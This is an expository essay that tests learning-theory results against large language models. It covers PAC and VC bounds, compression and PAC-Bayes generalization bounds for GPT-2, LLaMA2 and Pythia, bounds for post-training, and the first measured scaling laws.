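# How well formal learning theory has predicted the behavior of large language models

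## What learning theory claims and how a theorem can be tested on a language model

Learning theory is the mathematical study of how many examples a system needs to learn from, how well it will do on new cases, and what it cannot learn from any amount of data. The field developed in the 1970s and 1980s around small problems, such as sorting inputs into two groups. Theorists now apply its results to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and generates text by sampling from these probabilities.

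Engineers did not derive large language models from learning theory. In most sciences, reliable technology follows understanding, but *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) describes a field that advanced mainly through large experiments and measured performance. A working chatbot is not evidence for learning theory in the way that a rocket reaching orbit is evidence for the mechanics its designers used, so researchers have to test the theory separately.

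### How developers train a language model

Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model processes a large body of text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers, often billions, that determine its behavior) to lower the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred. Over the whole source of text, the average log loss is lowest for a model whose probabilities match the source's frequencies, and much of the theory about language models starts from that fact. Pretraining produces a base model.

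Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. As Nguyen describes it, developers fine-tune the model on instructions and then use reinforcement learning from human feedback to reinforce the behavior that human raters prefer. A theorem about models that minimize log loss is relevant to base models, but post-training changes the objective, so the theorem's premise may no longer hold. An experiment on a commercial chatbot may therefore not test the theorem.

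### The parts of a learning-theory result

A typical theorem assumes that examples come from a probability distribution. The learner receives a sample of n examples, usually drawn independently, and picks one model from a class of possible models. For a neural network, the class contains every setting of the parameters. A loss function measures the chosen model's errors. The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the model's average loss on new examples from the same distribution stays below a bound that shrinks as n grows. This probability is over the random draw of the sample, and δ allows for the chance that the sample is very unrepresentative.

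In *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), the computer scientist Leslie Valiant gave the best-known form of this kind of guarantee. He called a class of concepts learnable if some algorithm will, with high probability and in a feasible number of steps, find a rule that errs on only a small fraction of cases, whatever distribution the examples come from. The framework later became known as probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, "probably" because the sample may be unrepresentative and "approximately" because the rule may still have a small error.

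Valiant's own illustration is an urn with a very large number of marbles of S types, in unknown proportions. Valiant proved that 2h(S + ln h) draws are enough to be more than 99% sure of having seen types that make up all but 1% of the urn, with h = 100 for these tolerances. For ten types, that comes to 2,921 draws. This number depends on how many types there are, whatever their proportions. If every marble is of its own type, one can learn very little about the rest from a small sample.

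Theorems about language models often take this form. *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a trained model's next-token probabilities differ from the true ones by no more than a sum whose main term grows with |V|²/(Nn)^(1/4), where |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and the model is trained on N sequences of n tokens each. With a vocabulary of 50,000, and if the unstated constants are near one, this term drops below 1 (the largest difference two probabilities can have) only after about 4 × 10³⁷ training tokens, far more than are used in practice. The proof also sets a network-size parameter to the order of |V|^(n+1), which has about 4,700 digits for sequences of 1,000 tokens. The theorem establishes that the error shrinks with data under its premises, but it doesn't give experimenters a number to check.

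### Three kinds of result, and what would count against each

A worst-case guarantee covers every data source that its premises allow. The classic example uses the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class of models, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can sort into two groups in every possible way. If the class contains models with error arbitrarily close to zero, the lowest error rate that any algorithm can guarantee across all sources is roughly the VC dimension divided by n. *Rethinking generalization requires revisiting old ideas* (2017) points out that such bounds include neither the learning algorithm nor the rule it has to learn. Errors above the bound would count against it if they occurred more often than δ allows in a system that met the premises. An error far below the bound is consistent with it.

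An experimenter also cannot read the worst-case rate off a learning curve, the plot of error against the number of training examples, n. As Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, a curve is measured on one source, whereas the worst-case rate is based on whichever source has the highest error at each sample size, and that source can change as the sample grows. To observe the rate, an experimenter would have to measure many sources and keep only the highest error at each sample size. The error on each single source may fall exponentially even though the worst case falls only as 1/n.

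An early experiment found both exponential and 1/n learning curves. For *Can neural networks do better than the Vapnik-Chervonenkis bounds?* (1990), Cohn and Tesauro trained small networks with 50 inputs on sets of 40 to 500 examples, with twenty networks for each set size. When the networks had to detect whether more than half of their binary inputs were 1, the error fell exponentially. In a second task, where the inputs were real numbers between 0 and 1 and the networks had to detect whether their sum exceeded 25, the error fell as 1/n, the rate in the bound. Every curve lay below both of the bounds used for comparison, so the guarantees held, but for the binary task they were a poor guide to how much data the network needed. The bounds are very loose for today's large networks, which do better on new data than classical theory can guarantee. Nguyen still credits PAC bounds with helping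 to explain why networks often do better on new data when they have more data to train on.

An average-case prediction is easier to refute than a worst-case bound because it gives a value for something measurable, such as the error of a typical network after n examples, and the measured value can turn out higher or lower. It also requires a more specific assumption about the source of the data. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, see the field moving toward such predictions and away from rigorous worst-case bounds. A bound does not determine the typical learning curve. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) warns that PAC bounds hold with high probability over training sets while learning curves show the mean, and that converting one into the other can change the shape. Error can also rise for a while as n grows, even if the bound on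 it falls steadily.

An impossibility theorem rules out some achievement for every learner of a given kind. According to the no-free-lunch theorem, no single learning strategy generalizes on completely arbitrary data. Language models do generalize, but nobody takes this to refute the theorem. Researchers usually infer, as Simon and colleagues do, that real data have structure, such as the power law (Zipf's law) that word frequencies follow in many languages. So a model's success at a task the theorem rules out counts against applying the theorem to that model only if there are independent grounds for thinking that the model meets the premises. If a theorem sets a lower bound on a measurable rate, as one does for hallucination (the generation of plausible but false statements), the test is whether the measured rate falls below that bound.

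Some impossibility results depend on an unproved conjecture. Valiant observed that if good ciphers exist, some functions that are easy to compute are not learnable, because learning the encryption function from examples would amount to breaking the cipher. An algorithm that learned such functions would show that the cipher is insecure, but it would not refute Valiant's reasoning.

### Why no experiment tests a theorem alone

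A theorem has the form "if these premises hold, this conclusion follows", and no experiment can refute a correct theorem. Deriving a prediction about a real model also requires auxiliary assumptions about that model, such as that its data are independent samples.

Coin flips show what these assumptions do. Suppose a clerk records 1,000 flips of a fair coin and uses the share of heads to estimate the coin's chance of heads. For n independent flips, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the estimate is off by ε or more to 2·exp(−2nε²). With 1,000 flips and ε = 0.05, the limit is 1.35%. But the 1,000 records could arise in different ways.

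| How the 1,000 records arise | Estimates that miss by five points or more |
|---|---|
| Independent flips | 0.17% |
| Each flip repeats the previous result 60% of the time | about 1.1% |
| Ten independent flips, each copied 100 times | 75.4% |

In the bottom row, the estimate comes within five points of one half only if exactly five of the ten real flips are heads, which happens 24.6% of the time. It misses the other 75.4% of the time, more than fifty times the 1.35% limit. The inequality still holds when applied to the ten real flips, but the limit it gives is 190%. A bound this loose is called vacuous because it adds nothing to what we already knew.

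In the middle row, the flips are dependent, so the premise is false, but the misses stay within the limit because the bound is loose enough to allow for the dependence. Passing the test therefore does not show that the premises are true. Text has both kinds of dependence, since websites copy one another and the words of a document depend on the words before them.

The psychologist Paul Meehl explained what a failed prediction shows about a theory in *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable* (1990). A prediction follows from several assumptions together: the theory is true, the auxiliary theories are true, other things are equal, and the experimenter did set up the conditions described. If the prediction fails, logic shows only that at least one of these assumptions is false. In psychology, the false one may be the theory itself. But a learning theory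 theorem with a correct proof is true, so if a prediction based on it fails, one of the other assumptions must be false.

When a language model doesn't behave as a theorem predicts, there are usually several possible explanations. Training and test text may come from different sources, the training procedure may have missed the best model in the class, or the experimenter may have measured a different quantity from the one in the theorem. Some of these are easier to check than others. Nguyen notes that mathematics and code specify a network completely, which in principle makes formal analysis possible. The data are harder to analyze. Researchers can inspect every training example, but Simon and colleagues concede that no one has found a simple way to characterize the distributions behind the examples.

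Theories from statistical physics had proposed that error might fall exponentially if the range of possible networks had a "gap", with none performing just short of perfectly. In *How Tight Are the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Bounds?*, Cohn and Tesauro (1992) reported an exponential fall in some tasks but no evidence of the gap. Their earlier paper had already given three possible explanations: the learning process itself somehow avoided near-perfect solutions; the theory did not apply to their training method, back-propagation; or the theory needed some other mechanism to produce the exponential curve.

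### Four verdicts and three questions

Such a test can lead to one of four verdicts. A prediction held if measurements on real language models agreed with it in the form the theorem gives. It held under narrower conditions if measurements agreed with it in only some of the cases it covers, such as base models but not post-trained ones, or small models that researchers trained on artificial data. It failed if measurements contradicted it, which means at least one auxiliary assumption is untrue of the tested models. It is untestable as stated if no feasible measurement could contradict it, because the constants are missing, no real model comes near the premises, or the bound is vacuous. For example, the guarantee for the clerk's copied flips failed, and the error bound in *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* is untestable as stated.

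A prediction can hold and still deserve little credit, so for every case we also ask whether the prediction came before the data, whether it was quantitative, and whether the result could have come out otherwise.

Philosophers disagree about whether evidence supports a theory more strongly just because the theory predicted it in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) contrasts Karl Popper, who wanted confirmations to come only from risky predictions, with John Maynard Keynes, who thought the special virtue of prediction was imaginary. It also describes a thought experiment by Patrick Maher in which one person watches 99 coin flips and then states a hypothesis about all 100, while another writes down all 100 in advance and gets the first 99 right. Most people would trust the second person more about the last flip, because such a run of success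 suggests a reliable method. A theorist who already knows how models misbehave can search for assumptions that imply that behavior, and the resulting proof will still be valid. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) applies Popper's criticism of ad hoc hypotheses to isolated explanations that researchers build for a single surprising observation. A theorem proved after the fact can still gain support by yielding a further prediction that someone then checks.

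Meehl pointed out that better measurement makes a test harder to pass when the theory predicts a number, but easier when it predicts only a direction, because a large enough sample will show some difference between almost any two groups. The prediction that more training data will lower a model's error specifies only a direction, so its success gives little support to the theory behind it.

Philosophers disagree about the third question. Ronald Giere argued that facts used in building a hypothesis had no chance of refuting it. Colin Howson replied, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that whether a hypothesis conflicts with a fact doesn't depend on how its author arrived at it. His example was an estimate of the share of black tickets in an urn, which the draws used to make it support very well. For theorems, it seems best to ask which measurements would have contradicted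 the prediction once the premises and constants were fixed, regardless of how the theorist arrived at it.

A result about the learning rate, the size of the steps by which training adjusts a model's parameters, does well on all three questions. Developers tune this rate by trial, which is expensive for large models. In 2021, Yang and Hu published a mathematical analysis of infinitely wide networks. It led to a way of scaling the settings with width so that the best learning rate for a small model should stay close to the best for a large one. Simon and colleagues reproduce a 2022 test of this method on transformers, the network design behind most language models. The best rate stayed nearly constant across widths under the new scaling but fell as the models grew wider under the standard scaling, so the prediction could clearly have failed. Real networks have finite width, though, and Simon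 and colleagues write that the theory does not fully account for how well the method works at the widths people use.

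## Guarantees that a model will do as well on new data

A model with billions of parameters might memorize its training examples and do badly on everything else. Learning theorists measure this danger with the generalization gap, L(h) − L̂(h), where L(h) is the average loss of a model h on new examples from the same source as the training data, and L̂(h) is its average loss on the n training examples. Developers can compute L̂(h) directly, so an upper limit on the gap gives them an upper limit on L(h) without any new examples.

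### A bound from counting bits

The simplest bound for a large model requires only the length of a file that describes the model. It applies to a loss between 0 and 1, such as the share of next tokens that the model gets wrong, measured on n independent examples. If someone chose the model before seeing the examples, then by Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its expected loss on new data exceeds its average loss on the examples by ε or more is at most exp(−2nε²).

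A trained model doesn't meet that condition, because the training procedure picked it for its low loss on those same examples. Selection alone can produce an impressive record. If 1,000 people each flip a fair coin ten times, the chance that at least one of them gets ten heads is 62%. The proof allows for selection by counting the candidates. At most 2^k models have descriptions of k bits, so the probability that any of them has a gap of ε or more is at most 2^k · exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

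gap ≤ √( (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

The limit holds for all 2^k models at once, so the way in which training arrived at one of them makes no difference.

A model with 7 billion parameters at 16 bits per parameter takes 112 billion bits to describe. With a billion independent documents as the examples, the bound is about 6.2. The gap cannot exceed 1 when losses lie between 0 and 1, so the bound is vacuous. The value of δ hardly matters, because setting it to 1% adds only 4.6 to a numerator of 78 billion. To bring the bound below 1, the description would have to shrink to 2.9 billion bits, or 0.41 bits per parameter.

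If the developers round each parameter to 4 bits and count each of two trillion tokens as an example, the bound falls to about 0.07, so the error rate on new tokens would be at most seven percentage points above the rate in training. Most of the improvement comes from the larger count. Two trillion tokens would give 0.14 even at 16 bits, while a billion documents would still give 3.1 at 4 bits. But the 0.07 figure requires the extra assumption that the tokens are independent draws, which is false for text. It also applies only to the rounded model, which may have a higher training loss than the original.

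### Why the classical bounds were too loose

Counting works only for a finite set of models. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis found a way to handle infinite classes using a property now called uniform convergence, which means that, given enough examples, the training loss is close to the true loss for every model in the class at once. The VC dimension of the class, d, replaces the number of bits. For straight lines that divide a plane, d is 3, because a line can separate three suitably placed points in all eight possible ways but cannot separate any four points in every possible way. The bound on the gap between training loss and true loss is on the order of √(d/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. For neural networks, d grows with the number of parameters, and the bound becomes vacuous.

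*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) describes an experiment, published by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues in 2017, in which convolutional networks (a design for images) fit pictures with randomly assigned labels. Networks of this kind generalize well when the labels are real. With ten categories and random labels, no model can do better than 90% error on new pictures. A guarantee that depends only on the class of networks and the number of examples must therefore allow for a gap of 90 points between error on the training pictures and error on new ones. It must allow for the same gap when the labels are real, even though the actual gap is then small.

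One response was to consider only the networks that training finds. Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter argued in 2019 that uniform convergence may not give useful bounds even then. They constructed cases in which every network that training finds does well on new data, but a uniform convergence bound over just those networks is still vacuous. Each network fails badly on some other data set that the source could have produced, and the bound has to cover that case too.

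Other theorists proposed replacing the VC dimension with measures such as the size of the weights. In 2020, Yiding Jiang and colleagues compared more than 40 such measures on thousands of image networks. Several measures based on the size of the weights tended to rank the networks in the wrong order. Measures of how far one can change the parameters without raising the loss did better. A valid bound may therefore be useless for predicting which of two networks will generalize better.

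Double descent challenged a different part of the classical picture. Textbooks taught that as a model gains parameters, its error on new data follows a U-shaped curve, falling while the model captures real structure and rising as it starts to fit noise. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues in 2019, and Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues in 2020, drew attention to a second fall. The error peaks near the point where the model can just fit all its training data, then drops again as the model grows. Wilson traces the effect to work by Manfred Opper and colleagues in 1989 and reproduces it with a linear model.

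The linear case shows why it happens. With n data points and exactly n parameters, typically only one setting of the parameters fits every point, noise included, and it may need extreme values. With more parameters than points, infinitely many settings fit perfectly, and the usual method picks the one with the smallest weights, so extra parameters let it fit the data with less extreme values.

The U-shaped curve failed to predict how large image networks behave. This failure does not refute the VC theorems, because the upper limit they place on error can rise while the error itself falls. It also applies less directly to language models, since Wilson notes that many of them train on more tokens than they have parameters and so are not overparameterized.

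### Bounds that depend on the model found

One way to avoid the random-label problem is to let the bound differ from model to model. The counting proof gives each of the 2^k candidates an equal share of the permitted failure probability δ. A model h can instead get the share P(h)·δ, where the weights P(h) add up to at most 1 and are fixed before seeing the data. The term k ln 2 then becomes ln(1/P(h)). The bound still holds if the weights are poorly chosen, but it is looser.

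Compression bounds give more weight to models with short descriptions. If h compresses to C bits, then ln(1/P(h)) is at most about C ln 2 + 2 ln C, where the second term accounts for encoding the description's length. The number of parameters does not appear in this expression, so a huge network that compresses to a small file can get a better bound than a small network that doesn't compress. PAC-Bayes bounds, a closely related family, apply to a distribution over models. They include a penalty for the difference between this distribution and one fixed in advance, which can be fewer bits than are needed to specify a single model exactly.

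This approach can give different bounds for real and random labels. Wilson cites a 2017 result by Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy, who obtained a non-vacuous bound for networks trained on real images of handwritten digits and a vacuous one when the labels were noise. The bounds differ because labels that sort n examples into two groups at random take n bits to describe, and a model with a much shorter description cannot reproduce most such labelings. Wilson also reports a bound of 16.6%, at 95% confidence, on the error of an image classifier with millions of parameters on the CIFAR-10 set of small photographs.

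### Whole documents as examples

Language models raised two further difficulties. Tokens are not independent, and log loss has no upper limit. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) dealt with the dependence between tokens by treating each document as one example, whose loss is the average number of bits per token.

Independence depends on how one draws the documents, so one can draw independently even from a collection full of near-duplicates. The guarantee then covers only new draws from the same collection, duplicates included. For the web as a whole, independence remains an auxiliary assumption, because crawlers gather pages by following links.

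They limit the loss with prediction smoothing, which mixes the model's probabilities with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. Suppose the uniform part has a weight of 10%. With GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, every token has a probability of at least one in 500,000, so the loss cannot exceed 19 bits. Smoothing raises the loss by at most 0.15 bits per token, because it can reduce a probability by no more than a tenth. The bound now multiplies the square root by the range of possible losses, which is roughly 19 bits here.

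The remaining obstacle was file size. Lotfi and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters, using a method they call SubLoRA. Training starts from random parameters and adjusts only a short list of numbers, which fixed random matrices and low-rank products expand into changes to the full network. A random seed reproduces the starting parameters and the fixed matrices, so the file needs little more than the short list, which they round and compress further. They trained on OpenWebText, a collection of about nine billion tokens.

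| Version of GPT-2 small | Bound (bits per token) | Measured loss on held-out text |
|---|---|---|
| SubLoRA | 12.12 | 10.53 |
| Low-rank changes only | 13.09 | 11.21 |
| Short list only | 14.59 | 13.85 |
| Ordinary training | 70.76 | 4.35 |
| Random guessing | – | 15.62 |

Each bound lies above the measured loss, as it should, and the first three are below the 15.62 bits of random guessing. But the model with by far the lowest loss has a vacuous bound. A loss of 4.35 bits corresponds to choosing among about 20 equally likely tokens, and 10.53 bits to choosing among about 1,500. The SubLoRA model often writes ungrammatical text. The theorem guarantees that its top choice for the next token is wrong at most 96.41% of the time, so it is right at least about once in 28 attempts.

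The bounds depend on structure in language. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the tokens within each training sequence, the bounds got worse, and the bound for the most likely token became vacuous. The evidence that larger models have better bounds is weaker. Across five sizes from 124 million to 849 million parameters, the bound stayed between 11.95 and 12.12 bits, and the largest model did not have the best one. Lotfi and colleagues had tuned the smallest model more thoroughly than the others, which may have hidden some improvement with size.

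### Tokens as examples

For an ordinary model, there are too few documents to give a useful guarantee. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) counts tokens instead, without assuming that they are independent. At each position in the training text, it compares the model's loss on the token that appeared with the expected loss over all possible tokens, given the preceding text. The expected difference is zero whatever came before, so a running sum of these differences is a martingale, the mathematical model of a gambler's winnings in a fair game. Azuma's inequality limits how far a martingale with bounded steps is likely to drift, with the same exponential formula that Hoeffding's inequality gives for independent draws. The rest of the proof is the weighted count described above.

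So the number of tokens can replace n, and the earlier figure of 0.07 no longer needs the false assumption. But the bound now limits a different quantity, the average expected loss over the contexts in the training text when only the next token is redrawn. As Lotfi and colleagues note, the guarantee does not extend to contexts that differ from those in training, so it does not cover new documents.

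If a training document contains the first half of a famous quotation, drawing the next token again will almost always return the same one. A model that had memorized the quotation would do well on this measure without having learned anything general. Lotfi and colleagues reply that many contexts leave the next token open, especially at the start of a sentence, so repeating the training text isn't enough to do well. Because the true source of the text is unknown, they estimated how open these contexts are by sampling continuations from Meta's LLaMA2-7B. They also found a 97.9% correlation between an estimate of the bounded quantity and accuracy on other tasks. They calculated it from four sizes of GPT-2, and almost any measure that improves steadily with size would correlate strongly across four such models.

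The models are too small to have stored the text, which is a better reason to think the bound requires some generalization. LLaMA2-7B at 2 bits per parameter takes about 14 billion bits, and the researchers evaluated it on Amber, a collection of 1.2 trillion tokens, so the model has only about 0.012 bits per token.

Counting tokens instead of documents made a large difference. The researchers only rounded and compressed a publicly available GPT-2 small after training, and their bound for it was 7.61 bits on OpenWebText. For comparison, the ordinary GPT-2 small in the document-based work had a measured loss of 4.35 bits on the same dataset. The table gives their bounds for LLaMA2 on Amber in bits per token, where random guessing would give 14.97.

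| Model | 2 bits per parameter | 3 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 4.28 | 4.35 | 4.49 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 4.52 | 4.76 | 4.96 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 6.14 | 6.77 | 7.33 |

These were the first non-vacuous bounds for models that people used in practice. But the bounds get worse as the model grows, even though the larger LLaMA models generally predict the text better. With the data fixed, ten times as many parameters make the term under the square root ten times as large, which makes the penalty about 3.2 times as large. Choosing a model by these bounds would therefore mean picking the smallest one with the coarsest rounding.

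Comparisons with simpler models show how much linguistic skill a bound of 7.6 bits requires. Lotfi and colleagues computed the same kind of bound for Markov chains, which predict a token from counts of what followed the last few tokens. The best bound for a chain was 10.5 bits, so the GPT-2 bound requires more than word-pair statistics. But when they trained versions of GPT-2 that could use only the previous four tokens, the bound was 7.9 bits, and a context of 1,024 tokens improved it by just 0.3 bits. Very little of the guarantee therefore concerns the ability to follow a long text, which is much of what makes these models useful.

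Researchers have tried measures of complexity other than file size. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bases its bound on the number of features active inside the model, about 24,000 for GPT-2 small. The bound is 14.84 bits, compared with 15.62 bits for random guessing, and it becomes vacuous when the calibration sample shrinks from 200,000 to 32,000.

### Data that grow with the model

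Developers usually train larger models on more text, so it may be wrong to compare model sizes with the amount of data held fixed. Compute-optimal training divides a given computing budget between parameters and data to minimize loss, which works out to roughly 20 tokens per parameter. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) derives a bound for models trained this way.

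The newer bound replaces Azuma's inequality with one that accounts for how much the loss actually varies from token to token. Let c be the length of the model's description per training token, measured in nats (a nat is 1.44 bits). The main term is proportional to √(c/2) in the older bound and to c in the newer one. At 3 bits per parameter and 20 tokens per parameter, c is about 1/9, so the multiplier falls from 0.24 to 0.11.

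Finzi and colleagues work through a typical case with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The main term contributes 1.2 nats per token, smoothing about 0.47, variation in the loss 0.03 and rounding 0.1, so the gap is at most 1.8 nats. The training loss is about 2 nats, so the model's loss on redrawn tokens could be almost twice that without violating the bound. Guessing at random would give a loss of about 11 nats.

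They then evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of open models whose training data are public, using checkpoints trained on about 20 tokens per parameter and rounding the parameters to 4 bits. They left out the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, because the rounding method failed on it. The bound improved with model size because the loss became less variable and rounding did less damage, but these effects reduced only the smaller terms. The two largest terms, which account for most of the bound, did not shrink, because the number of bits per training token stayed the same.

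To argue that those terms should shrink too, the researchers estimated how much information a model takes in during training from the area between its loss curve and its final loss. This amount grew roughly as the square root of the number of parameters, and so more slowly than the data. The bounds based on it were looser than the others at Pythia's sizes but improved steadily, and the trend suggests they would become tighter than the others at 20 to 30 billion parameters. The word "provably" in the title applies fully only to the inequality, which is a theorem. The claim that the gap shrinks with scale also relies on measured regularities in how loss falls, which the next section examines. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't explain why the models contain so little information. Their result, like the earlier token-based one, covers only redrawn tokens in training contexts.

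A newer method, from *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026), reduces the description length much further. A student model generates candidate texts for its own training, and a teacher model trained on real data selects among them. The file records only which candidates the teacher selected. Anyone with the file, the student's starting point and the random seed can regenerate the candidates and repeat the training. Recording a selection takes almost no space when the student and teacher agree, so the file grows only as the student learns something from the teacher.

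For compute-optimal language models, this takes about 1 bit per parameter. Qiu and colleagues report that, for models with billions of parameters, the resulting bounds are better than 4-bit rounding would give even if rounding did not make the model worse. The bounds also get tighter as models and data grow together. The guarantee applies to the student, a separate model whose loss closely follows the teacher's.

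### Bounds for post-training

The bounds so far concern log loss, which post-training does not aim to minimize. The chat version of LLaMA2-7B has a worse bound than the base model, 4.54 bits compared with 4.28, because training for dialogue made it worse at predicting web text. Being worse at predicting web text has little bearing on how well the model answers questions.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, bounded the accuracy of the answers themselves. They studied reinforcement learning in which a program checks each answer, for example by running code the model wrote. They treat prompts as the examples and assume they are drawn independently, so the guarantee does cover new prompts from the same source. Sampling makes the answers random, but one can generate the random numbers separately, before choosing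 the model. Each answer is then a fixed function of the prompt, those numbers and the model, so the usual proof applies.

Zhu and colleagues' bound counts only the change that post-training makes to the base model. They first train a teacher model without tight limits on its size, then transfer its skill to a student model whose update may have as few as one adjustable number. If the update took 100 bits and there were 10,000 training prompts, with many sampled answers to each, the bound would subtract only about 6 percentage points from the training accuracy. In four areas, including mathematics and programming, the guaranteed accuracy came within 6–11% of the measured accuracy of the fine-tuned models. The students kept 84–97% of the performance of a standard fine-tuning method, and their updates were on average about 15,000 times more compressible than their teachers'.

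These are the tightest results in this group, and the prediction held for the compressed students. The proof requires the base model to be independent of the prompts. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026), which applies similar bounds to models that grade answers, likewise treats the frozen base model as fixed in advance. This assumption would fail if the prompts or close copies of them appeared in the pretraining text, which is a realistic worry for public test questions. The bound would also be weak for a model whose post-training changed billions of parameters in ways that do not compress.

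### What a bound adds to a test on new text

Someone who only wants to know how well a model will do on new text can more easily test it on text held back from training. Nobody used that text to select the model, so there is no need to count candidates, and k drops out of the formula. With 10,000 independent documents and 95% confidence, the uncertainty is 1.2% of the range of the loss. If the measured loss of 4.35 bits for the ordinary GPT-2 small came from such a sample, the guarantee after smoothing would be about 4.7 bits, compared with 70.76 from the compression bound for the same model. Zhu and colleagues note that the penalty for description length in their own bound also disappears when the evaluation data played no part in choosing the model.

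The case for compression bounds must therefore rest on their value as explanations. They show that if a model fits a large body of text and has a short description, its low loss cannot be mostly due to chance in which model was selected. But developers can calculate such a bound only after training, from the finished model's loss and file size, so they cannot use it to predict how well a planned model will do. Finzi and colleagues also started from the known fact that nobody has observed the gap dominating the loss on new text, which would eventually happen if the gap shrank more slowly than the training loss. Their result therefore accommodates this observation more than it predicts it.

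The gap is also small in pretraining because developers often use most of the text only once. The loss on a batch just before the model trains on it is therefore a loss on new text, apart from duplicates. The average training loss, recorded this way, should be close to the loss on a held-out sample, and seeing this requires no theorem about compression. Finzi and colleagues describe the gap as extremely small when models make few passes over the data. Most of the loss comes from the unpredictability of text and from the model's failure to fit the training data better, and a bound on the gap covers neither.

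By the standards set out in the first section, the classical bounds are untestable as stated for large language models because they are vacuous. The compression bounds were quantitative and they held, but under narrower conditions. They apply mostly to compressed copies and, where the examples are tokens, only to the contexts in the training text. Measurements were also almost certain to agree with them, because they limited the gap to 1.8 nats when it was already known to be close to zero.

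Repeated data would provide a harder test, because the gap between performance on training data and on new data then becomes large enough to measure. Qiu and colleagues report that their description lengths predict gradual overfitting when a model makes several passes over the same text. Researchers had long known that repetition increases overfitting, so only the predicted size of the effect would distinguish this account from others.

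### Models with equal loss and different behavior

Even a bound that gave the exact loss on new text would leave much of a model's behavior undetermined. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, demonstrated this with a toy language in which every sentence has equal numbers of a's and b's, and all the a's come before the b's. They trained transformers on these sentences, then gave them openings that already broke the second rule, such as "abaa", to see whether the models would still make the numbers match.

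An ordinarily trained model kept to the first rule in 43.7% of cases. Two more models received additional training examples, chosen to encourage this behavior in one and discourage it in the other. All three reached the same minimal loss on new sentences from the language, but they differed widely in how often they kept to the rule. Log loss could not reflect this difference because openings like "abaa" never occur in the language.

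A model with low average loss can fail on very rare prompts as well as on prompts that never occur. Reizinger and colleagues proved that rare prompts can cause this problem for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. In an idealized setting, they take a model with this ability and change its predictions only on a few long prompts, so that it answers them incorrectly. These prompts are so rare that the new model's average log loss can be as close as one likes to the original's. The construction is artificial and doesn't show that training would produce such a model, but it does show that low log loss alone cannot guarantee in-context learning.

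Something other than the loss must then determine which of the equally good models training finds. Wilson, who also co-wrote the compression papers by Lotfi, Finzi and Qiu, thinks it is largely a soft inductive bias toward simplicity, meaning that the model can represent complicated solutions but tends toward simple ones when they fit the data equally well. His example is a 15th-order polynomial with larger penalties on its higher-order terms. It fits a straight line when the data lie on one and uses its extra flexibility only when the data require it. In his tests on three problems of different complexity, it matched or outperformed both a second-order polynomial and an unpenalized 15th-order one at every sample size.

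Wilson argues that large networks behave similarly. Trained networks with more parameters can compress to smaller files than trained networks with fewer. He suggests that solutions which tolerate small changes to their parameters, and are therefore easier to compress, take up more of the space of possible networks as that space grows. In one experiment he cites, researchers drew parameters at random until they found a network with low training loss, and it generalized competitively with networks trained in the usual way. If so, the preference doesn't come mainly from the training algorithm. (Some arguments about whether AI systems would scheme also count possible networks, and a later section takes them up.)

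This reasonably answers the claim that generalization in large networks defies all existing theory, but it answers Reizinger and colleagues less completely. Wilson says it is an open question why larger models prefer compressible solutions, so the theorem relies on a fact about trained networks that it doesn't explain. A model's simplicity also depends on the language used to describe it. The choice of language matters little for a bound on a model trained on trillions of tokens, but it could determine which of two continuations of "abaa" counts as simpler. Wilson's account gives no reason to expect 43.7% in that experiment rather than 10% or 90%. To predict such a figure, a theorist would have to fix a measure of simplicity before training and derive from it how the model will respond to prompts absent from its training text.

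## Predicting how fast loss falls as data and models grow

A bound on the generalization gap covers only a small part of a language model's loss. Developers planning a larger model want to predict its total loss before paying for the training run, so they train small models, fit a curve to the losses and extend it. Theorists have tried to derive the same curve from the statistics of text.

### Measured power laws

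Loss usually follows a power law in the amount of data, L = c·D^(−p), where L is the loss, D is the amount of data, and c and p are constants. Ten times as much data then multiplies the loss by 10^(−p) from any starting point, and the curve is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The smaller p is, the more data it takes to reduce the loss by a given factor. Halving the loss takes four times as much data if p is 0.5 and about 1,500 times as much if p is 0.095.

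The exponent of 0.095 for data comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), in which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained transformers on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. They found an exponent of 0.076 for the number of parameters, so doubling a model's size cut its loss by about 5%. They measured these laws rather than deriving them from theory, and wrote that they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of the laws, which made it difficult to know when to trust them.

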